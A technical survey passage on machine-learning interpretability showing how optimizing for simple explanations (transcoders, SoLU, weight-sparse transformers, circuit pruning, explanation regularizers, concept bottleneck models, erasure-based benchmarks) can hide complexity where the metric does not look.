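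The toy model shows that training can find a shortcut, but not that the shortcut was the sparsest option. If a transcoder can add a constant to its outputs, it could copy the model's five neurons. That copy would also be perfectly accurate, with an average of 1.25 active latents, compared with about two for the trained transcoder.

The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced which latents contributed to the model's top prediction. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, whereas with single-layer transcoders it built up evenly with depth. The Gemma transcoders came from different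 teams, so other differences in training could partly explain the contrast.

Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can give different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software license contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Single-layer transcoders have latents for lists of present-tense verbs that help produce this prediction. These latents were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Turning them down made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented license, the same change shifted its predictions toward forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no matching latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looks like pure memorization. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the single-layer version could be wrong, but its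 latents do affect predictions on text that the model cannot have memorized.

Some readers of the work were less worried. One argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it predicts the wrong behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. In this toy model, such a test could easily find nothing. The four units

$$\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3)$$

add up to exactly $i$ for all inputs between −1 and 1, in a single step. They fail only further out. With $a = b = 0$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the model's answer is 1 and theirs is 0. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. This difference would matter to an engineer who edits the first layer's output, since the one-step circuit implies that the final answer will not change.

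Another reader saw the license example as a single missing latent. The researchers answered that the loss makes such omissions likely, but agreed that they need more cases. The most direct challenge to their explanation came from someone who trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3 with a separate length penalty for each layer. This removes the discount for writing to many layers, but it barely changed how active latents were spread across layers. Either the discount is not the main cause, or the penalty was too weak to counteract it. The researchers also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

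Newer designs let the transcoder distribute its active latents more freely. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares a fixed number per layer with a total that the transcoder can divide among layers, using 360 active latents in both cases. Dividing the total among layers raised one score for how much of a prediction the latents explain from 0.577 to 0.617, and another from 0.894 to 0.902. Both scores penalize only the part of the computation that passes through reconstruction error. The transcoder for the Boolean model has no reconstruction error, so it would score perfectly even though it leaves out the second step.

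## What happens when architectures and circuits are tuned to look simple

SAEs and transcoders describe a language model in other terms without changing it. Some researchers have instead changed the model to make its own neurons and weights easier to read. Others search a trained model for the smallest circuit that does a task. These last two approaches both optimize a measure of simplicity, and in both, complexity has appeared in places the measure does not cover.

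### SoLU

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic changed the activation function in the MLP layers of language models, hoping that more neurons would come to stand for one thing. Most transformers used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that treats each neuron separately. The replacement, called a softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

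The fractions add up to 1 over the layer, and large inputs get most of the total. If one neuron gets an input of 4 and three others get 0, the 4 becomes 3.79. If all four get an input of 1, each 1 becomes 0.25. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks, which encourages features to form in their own neurons during training.

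By itself, SoLU made neurons look much clearer, but the models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. This is expected if superposition helps a network and SoLU suppresses it. Elhage and colleagues then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's average value and divides by the standard deviation. With this change, models with one to 64 layers (up to about 50 billion parameters) matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

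To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the paper's authors rated 600 neurons, 60 from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. Raters spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

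In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 percent (20 of 60 neurons) to 42 percent (25 of 60). Chance could easily produce that difference, but the sample is too small to rule out a much larger gain. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent subtler concepts, which a rater would miss in two minutes.

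SoLU accounts for only part of the increase in neurons rated interpretable, because the extra LayerNorm also contributed. In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function, the share was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models.

The SoLU models did help the researchers understand the first MLP layer. They had previously made almost no progress on that layer in any model, but in the SoLU models they easily found neurons there with clear meanings. For example, three neurons in early layers respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not to the English word.

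### What the LayerNorm restores

The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, while the next step of the network receives the values after it. These can be very different, as four inputs to a layer of four neurons show (leaving out the LayerNorm's learned constants):

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
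| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the first input's activations are one-fifth the size of the second's, but the LayerNorm turns both into the same vector. SoLU can therefore shrink a whole activation pattern without reducing its effect on the rest of the model.

Suppose the third row is a feature with its own neuron and the first row is an unrelated feature spread over two neurons. After SoLU, the spread feature activates the first neuron a tenth as strongly as the other feature does, so a rater who looks only at the strongest activations would never see it. After the LayerNorm, it is 58 percent as strong. In the last row, both features are present and the spread one almost disappears. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real SoLU models have two such tiers of features, and that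 the second tier, the spread features, matters mainly when no feature from the first is active.

The algebra makes the same point. Every neuron in a layer divides by the same total, $\sum_j e^{x_j}$, and the LayerNorm cancels any factor that all neurons share, so

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x}).$$

A network that never divided by the total would give exactly the same outputs. The division changes only the activations that a rater sees.

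To look for hidden features in a real model, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand snippets for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, snippets that did not fit this description were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. However, the researcher did not sort the snippets blind, studied only one neuron this way, and made no comparison with an ordinary model, whose weak activations are often mixed too. The recovery in performance is further evidence of hidden features, but the LayerNorm may also have made training easier, which was the original reason for adding it. SoLU probably hid features, but nobody knows how many, or whether they are harder to interpret than they would be in an ordinary model.

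Elhage and colleagues thought SoLU both helped and hurt interpretability, but they considered it a net gain because they understood many more features than before. In a note added later, they became more pessimistic about the rating. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely once someone optimizes for clear top activations. They now think the rating is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic architectures. These judgments can both be right, because more readable neurons help a researcher looking for features to study, even though the 60 percent figure can't support a claim that the layer contains no other features.

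The later *Sparse Transformer* removes this hiding place by keeping only the eight largest of each MLP layer's 8,192 activations and setting the rest to exactly zero, so no later step can enlarge them. On a yes-or-no test of neuron descriptions, 100 of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model had one-eighth as many neurons per layer, but widening it to 8,192 raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. The test chose active passages in proportion to their activation strength, so it still covers weak activations less thoroughly. The model is also tiny and was trained only on children's stories.

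### Weight-sparse transformers

Limiting how many neurons are active does not limit how many others each one connects to. Gao and colleagues limited the connections in the small Python-code models whose circuits were described earlier. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of activations in most parts of the network. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage is certainty that interactions are sparse, with no stray weights left over from features sharing neurons.

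Finding a circuit is a second optimization. Each node gets an adjustable number that decides whether the node stays or is frozen at its average activation. Gradient descent then minimizes

$$\text{task loss} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept}),$$

where the constant $c$ sets the price of a node. Gao and colleagues next adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They also rescale the circuit's final outputs, and say it is unclear whether this is justified. For every combination of model and task, they tried 256 settings of the search.

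The clearest result is the 12-node circuit that closes strings with the right quotation mark. Gao and colleagues checked parts of their account of this circuit on ordinary code. They assumed that what the circuit's attention head looks for (its query) is constant. Making the query constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so this simplification loses about a sixth of the head's contribution. Only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across all the training text.

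Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

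Some complexity may also have moved into the activations. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node in a circuit with a switch that has only two values. Fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller, but generally made this replacement work less well. The results were noisy, but they suggest that nodes in the sparsest models carry more information in how active they are, which counting edges doesn't measure.

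A sparse model can also help interpret an ordinary one if researchers train the two together, with small networks that translate activations between them. In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect.

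### Circuits for a task the model does not do

In February 2026, Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship program, repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple English stories. He confirmed that circuits in weight-sparse models were smaller than those in an ordinary model at the same task loss, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable, and he then tested whether they described what the full model does.

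In the simplest task, the model continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found circuits of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 percent of the time. These circuits cannot explain the model's behavior, because the model itself doesn't give these answers. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but a 30-node circuit would still look like a very compact explanation.

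The search can do this because it has many circuits to choose from. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ different sets of 30 nodes. Removing a node also changes the inputs of the nodes after it, so the search can assemble a computation that never happens in the full model. Earlier work on images found that removing the right parts of a network with random weights can make it perform well.

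Circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. In the full model, an attention head in one pronoun circuit attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned version, the head attends equally to every word, and this still works because the only signals left for it to copy are strong on names and weak elsewhere. Another node detects questions in the pruned model, but its activation in the full model does not indicate whether a sentence is a question.

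The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names differ in gender. On these, a circuit gets the same answers whether it matches the gender of the first name or chooses the opposite of the second. The full model must mostly match the first name, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent even when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. Two searches that differed only in their random starts could therefore support opposite explanations of how the model chooses the pronoun.

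Normalization can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 to the evidence for the right word, and the final normalization divides by 20, giving 0.5. If the search keeps one of these nodes and removes most other activity, the normalization might divide by only 2, again giving 0.5, so the circuit appears to match the full model with a tenth of the evidence. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, circuits with the same loss became much larger. This is not a complete remedy, because on the two-person task it made circuits generalize better in his larger model but worse in the smaller one.

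The choice of ablation also matters. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. He later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed around 100 nodes.

Drori thinks the results show that the pruning method used to search for circuits is flawed, but are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. That is fair, but the main evidence for such training is that it makes circuits about 16 times smaller, and Gao and colleagues measured those circuits with the same kind of search. Drori proposes checking whether the difference survives with a search that has to find faithful circuits.

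The three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand have better support than the average circuit. They used their account of the nested-list circuit to correctly predict mistakes in the full model, which would be unlikely to work if the circuit were an artifact of the search. They also found that removing circuits from the full model badly hurt performance. The nonsense circuit could not pass such a test, because the full model cannot do that task to begin with. But a circuit could still pass if its nodes matter in the full model but play different roles there.

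### Removing parts in every combination

A stricter search would test many ablations instead of one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unused parts is removed, completely or partly. They give each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each input. The test may multiply the part by any number from $g$ to 1, so it can remove the part completely only if $g$ is 0 and must leave it unchanged if $g$ is 1.

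They show why this matters with a fake explanation that is only a lookup table. For each training input, it invents a separate part that produces the model's output and treats all the other parts as unused. The explanation reproduces the model perfectly when every unused part is removed at once, but it fails when only a random half of them are removed, because the rest interfere with the output.

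Bushnaq and colleagues think circuits found by searches like Gao and colleagues' are very unlikely to survive this test, because those searches optimize a circuit for one particular ablation. They built the test into the training of their own method, which splits a model's weight tables into simple parts. An adversary looks for the most damaging combination of removals while the method learns to withstand it. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the method needed an average of 205 parts per token out of about 10,000 in use.

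Even this explanation fails under a stronger attack. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to withstand the removals that someone might actually want to make when studying or editing the model. Requiring it to withstand every removal would be the wrong goal, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise here too. Their standard is sensible, but it depends on the user and doesn't specify how many steps of attack an explanation should withstand.

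Newer ways of getting small circuits avoid the drawbacks of weight-sparse training but still use easier tests. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) retrained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to use less than half a percent of their attention connections, with little loss of performance. Circuits then had 5 to 97 times fewer edges. Draye and colleagues tried replacing the removed parts with zeros and with averages, and for each model reported whichever gave the smallest circuit. They did the same for the original models, so this doesn't necessarily exaggerate the improvement. But it means they chose the test by its result, and Drori's experience suggests that the test that gives the smallest circuits may be the less faithful one.

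In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a trained model's weight table as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. They tested this on models of up to 27 billion parameters. At equal accuracy, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than circuits made from transcoders. They chose units by ranking their estimated importance, which leaves less room than training a mask does for introducing computations the original model doesn't perform. They tested both keeping and removing each circuit, and repeated some tests using zeros instead of averages as the replacement values. But they too replaced all the excluded units at once.

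By contrast, when Zhang pruned a finished vision transformer, the circuits gained nodes.

### Interpreting single weights

One can also test weight-sparse training without searching for circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) removes one weight at a time from the full model and checks where the predictions change in a sample of the model's usual kind of text. A language model then reads the affected passages and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

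To score a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds, the recovery is

$$R_f = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They calculate the same quantity for the opposite rule, $R_{\neg f}$, and take the smaller of $R_f$ and $1 - R_{\neg f}$ as the score. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds for at most half of all tokens. The import rule scores almost perfectly because restoring the weight on those two words recovers nearly all of the effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovers almost none.

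The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that pass. In the last column, a weight passes only if the average score on ten new samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
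| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The headline figure depends heavily on the test. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract for the study, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, matching the middle column. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches no column. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 points. The four models stayed in the same order throughout, and the ratio between sparse and dense grew as the test became stricter.

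Drori's two models have the same architecture, but only about 2 percent of the sparse model's weights are nonzero. Out of every 10,000 weights, the sparse model has about 200 to explain, and 19 of those pass the strictest test, leaving 181 unexplained. In the dense model, all 10,000 need explaining and 150 pass, leaving 9,850. The dense model therefore has more interpretable weights, but also over 50 times as many unexplained ones.

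This is better evidence for weight-sparse training than circuit size is, because a weight's effect is measured in the full model and so can't be an artifact of a circuit search. Part of the gap may still come from measurement, since a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is harder to distinguish from noise. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Most of the rules only name a few tokens, and as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

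They also suggest training models to raise the share of interpretable weights. A model could then improve its score by adding backup weights. Suppose a weight helps with both import statements and closing brackets, and training adds a second weight that can take over the brackets. Removing the first weight would now affect only import statements, so it would pass the test with a simple rule even though it still helps with both.

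## Training on explanations and human-named concepts

SoLU and weight-sparse training change a model's parts in the hope that explanations will become simpler. Researchers have also put the explanation itself into the loss. An explanation regularizer is an extra penalty on explanations that have some unwanted property:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty on the explanation}.$$

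Training can penalize explanations that an expert rejects, that are too long, or that fit the model badly. Most of this work predates sparse autoencoders and uses small networks that classify images, patients or text.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a small gray square to one corner of each MNIST digit image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6 percent of the training images correctly but only 55 percent of the test images, compared with 96 percent on normal MNIST.

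To stop the network from relying on the square, they penalized its input gradient there, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. The loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

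The first term rewards right answers, the second penalizes sensitivity to the marked pixels, and the third keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. With this penalty, test accuracy rose to the level reached on normal MNIST. In another dataset, each row combined measurements of a flower and of a tumor, and either set could be used to predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92 to 81 percent, but barely changed the accuracy of a network trained to ignore them.

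These results are convincing because the tests don't use gradients. Randomizing the shade shows directly whether the network depends on it. A low penalty would not show this, because the shade takes only ten values in training, and the network's response could be flat at each value and steep in between. The gradient would then be zero on every training image even though the shade still determined the answer. The penalty also vanishes when the model is exactly undecided, however sensitive the model is to the marked pixels. With two classes, for example, the sum $\log p + \log(1-p)$ peaks at $p = 1/2$, so its slope there is zero.

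The method also needs someone who knows which inputs are irrelevant, though that person may not have to mark many examples. In a toy dataset with two equally good rules, marking 50 images (0.2 percent of the data) switched the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included some of them. When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the inputs it is most sensitive to, and train another to avoid them. An expert can then choose between the two. On the digits with gray squares, the second network already matched normal accuracy, although some later networks used the square again.

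### Penalizing long or inaccurate explanations

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted networks that a doctor could step through by hand. Their method, tree regularization, rewards a network if a small decision tree can imitate it. They fit a tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions and count how many questions it asks on average:

$$\Omega(W) = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^N \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}_W, x_n),$$

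where $W$ is the network's weights and $x_n$ is one of $N$ training examples. Gradient descent can't use $\Omega$ directly, because fitting a tree is not a differentiable operation. They therefore train a second small network, $\hat\Omega$, to estimate the path length from the weights, by minimizing $\sum_j (\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j))^2$ over recent and random sets of weights. The main network's loss then includes $\lambda\hat\Omega(W)$.

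On records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the method predicted outcomes better than ordinary weight penalties when the tree had to be small. At average path lengths of 2 to 10, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A specialist thought the tree for predicting ventilator need was sensible. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

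The penalty counts the questions in the tree but not the cases where the tree and the network disagree. Across twelve prediction tasks, they agreed on 81 to 93 percent of test cases. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where they disagreed in about one case in five. Complexity could be hidden in the cases where they disagree, because complicated behavior there is not penalized. The networks were also more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data, and some of that advantage may come from cases that the imitating tree gets wrong. The agreement figures also need a baseline, because if a network predicts survival for 85 percent of patients, a tree that always answers "survives" agrees with it 85 percent of the time.

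An average path length can also hide long paths. A tree that needs two questions for 90 percent of patients and 20 for the rest has an average of 3.8. Wu and colleagues chose the average so that a few unusual patients would not count too heavily against an accurate tree. This makes sense for predicting typical cases, but a doctor may most want an explanation for the unusual ones. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) uses a separate tree for each of several predefined groups when one tree fits the network poorly.

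Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalize inaccuracy instead of length. Their method, ExpO, is meant for explanations like LIME's. For each training input $x$, it samples $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, fits the best linear formula $\beta_x$ to the model's outputs there, and adds the remaining error to the loss:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \bigl(f(x'_j) - \beta_x^\top x'_j\bigr)^2.$$

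In the regression tests, this reduced the error of explanations by at least about 25 percent, and often by more than 50, without making the models less accurate. In an example on housing data, LIME's explanation of an ordinary network used all eleven inputs, while its explanation of the ExpO network used seven. An earlier workshop paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), also reports that explanations of digit classifiers changed far less between similar images.

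Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are only proxies for usefulness, so they also asked people to use explanations to change a model's prediction. People found this easier with the ExpO model. A second measure like this can reveal a Goodhart effect, but here the result supported the scores.

ExpO's penalty still doesn't account for how the explanations of different inputs fit together. A network could follow a different linear formula around every input, and each explanation would be accurate although nobody could learn them all. A version of ExpO that needs less computation, which varies one feature at a time, also misses interactions between features. For the function $x_1x_2$, the output is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so the penalty is zero even though no linear formula is exact when both vary. In the experiments, this version did improve explanations,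 but by less on average than full ExpO.

Tree regularization and ExpO can also rank models in opposite orders. A decision tree with one question can reproduce a model that outputs 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. But if the sampled points have a normal distribution centered on the threshold, the best straight line leaves 36 percent of the output's variation unexplained. A linear formula fits a weighted sum of eleven inputs perfectly, but a tree may have to be very large to approximate it. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains small decision trees poorly. How easy a model is to explain therefore depends on the form of explanation, even before anyone optimizes for it.

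### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of penalizing explanations after the fact, a designer can make the model reason through concepts that people have named. *Concept bottleneck models* do this in two steps, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The encoder $g$ turns an input, such as a photo of a bird, into a number for each concept, such as "has wings" or "has a black cap". The classifier $f$ predicts the species from these numbers alone. The training data include labels for the concepts as well as the species. A birdwatcher can then read the concepts and correct them. If the model missed a black cap, they can set that concept to 1 and see whether the predicted species changes.

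This works as intended only if each number contains information about its own concept and nothing else. Suppose gulls and terns are equally common and the only concept is "has wings". Since both have wings, the model should have to guess the species. But the encoder can output 0.981 for gulls and 0.984 for terns. The classifier then subtracts 0.9825 and multiplies the result by 4,000, which gives −6 for gulls and 6 for terns, or 99.75 percent confidence in the right species either way. A reader who rounds the numbers sees only that both birds have wings.

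Training the two steps together rewards this, because the concept losses for 0.981 and 0.984 differ by only 0.003, while the species loss falls from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to about 0.002. Researchers call the extra information "leakage". It is another form of disguised complexity, because the list of concepts is as short as before and every concept is correct.

### Experiments on leakage

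*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested for leakage with artificial data in which the concepts had no relation to the class. A model that used unrounded concept scores (soft concepts) still classified with high accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no (hard concepts) reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, as expected.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether digits were odd or even, in a dataset that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image, which can't distinguish odd from even, but the model's soft values (probabilities) still helped predict the label. One likely reason is that a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The paper suggests that when soft values predict the label better than hard yes-or-no values, this is a warning that the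 list of concepts doesn't suit the task.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the gap in bits:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $c$ is the hard concepts, $\hat c$ the soft ones and $H$ the remaining uncertainty about the label $y$. With the gulls and terns, the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft one leaves none, so one bit leaks.

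The measure can also count well-calibrated uncertainty as leakage. Suppose only terns have black caps, and the model gives the cap a well-calibrated probability of 0.6 in blurry photos and 0.9 in sharp ones, with both kinds of photo equally common. If $c$ is the model's rounded answer, the hard concept is always yes and leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the species, while the soft concept leaves 0.72. The formula gives 0.09 bits of leakage, even though the soft concept's probabilities describe only the cap.

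It can also report no leakage when there is some. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) looks at one concept at a time. It defines task leakage as a concept's predicted value having more information about the label than its true value has:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

It treats leakage between concepts separately. Suppose the "wings" value also records whether the bird has a black cap, and "black cap" is itself on the list and correct. The hard concepts then contain all the information about the species, so the earlier formula gives zero, even though "wings" has task leakage. If the birdwatcher changes "black cap" to no, the predicted species may not change, because "wings" still indicates a tern. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also uses information theory to measure leakage.

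### Remedies for leakage

Rounding is the simplest remedy for leakage, but it loses the difference between a faint cap and an obvious one. The method in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* keeps some of that information by running the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging the rounded results. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent on the data with irrelevant concepts and recovered on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts matters. Averaging the unrounded results gave higher accuracy on every dataset, which the paper takes as a sign that leakage had returned.

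Even concepts rounded to yes or no can carry more information than their names suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about MNIST digits. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images. The paper also found that making concepts uncorrelated does not fully prevent this leakage.

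*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews designs that change more of the model. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one to lose less accuracy, but this creates more room for leakage and may make them less interpretable than the original design. Energy-based models replace the classifier with a score for how well a set of concepts fits a label. The information bottleneck preserves information about a chosen factor while compressing the rest of the representation. This targets leakage more directly than rounding because it doesn't assume that one bit per concept is the right amount.

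Removing leakage does not always improve a model. If telling gulls from terns requires the shape of the bill and nobody listed bill shape as a concept, a model without leakage will make more mistakes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that the chosen concepts limit how far any design can escape the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. One compromise is a bypass, a separate path for information that the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* observes that a bypass still leaks, since it gives this information a direct route to the prediction. But a visible bypass keeps bill shape out of a number labeled "wings", and ablating the bypass would show how much the model depends on unnamed information.

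### Optimizing explanation benchmarks

Benchmarks for text explanations have a similar weakness. An explanation here is a set of highlighted words $e$ from a text $x$, and erasure-based scores test it by deleting words. If $f$ is the model's confidence in its original answer, two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x).$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is high if those words alone are enough to support the prediction. For example, if a model is 70 percent sure that a review is positive and 40 percent sure after the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

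Hsia and colleagues inflated these scores by wrapping a classifier in a second model that recognizes whether a text is complete or a fragment produced by the test. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. For fragments, the wrapper outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. On film reviews, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for the best real method without it. The sum of the two scores, which cannot exceed 1, rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on average.

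They also tested EVAL-X, a benchmark meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a period in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. Simple encodings could still get the best possible score. This is much like concept leakage, except that the choice of what to highlight carries the answer, rather than the decimals in the concept scores.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, by Zhou and Shah, searched directly for explanations of a film-review classifier's outputs. The search built each ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It looked for rankings that scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over different numbers of deleted words. The table compares the result with three established methods and with random rankings.

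| Method | Optimized score | Answer flips without the top word (%) | Words deleted before the answer flips (%) | Planted sentences found | Planted word swaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4 | 40.6 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4 | 72.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

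Lower is better in the fourth column, and higher is better in the others. The search did not optimize the measures in the third and fourth columns, but it did about as well as the best methods on one and better than all of them on the other. It did poorly on only one measure, the one on which random rankings scored best, and Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the measure.

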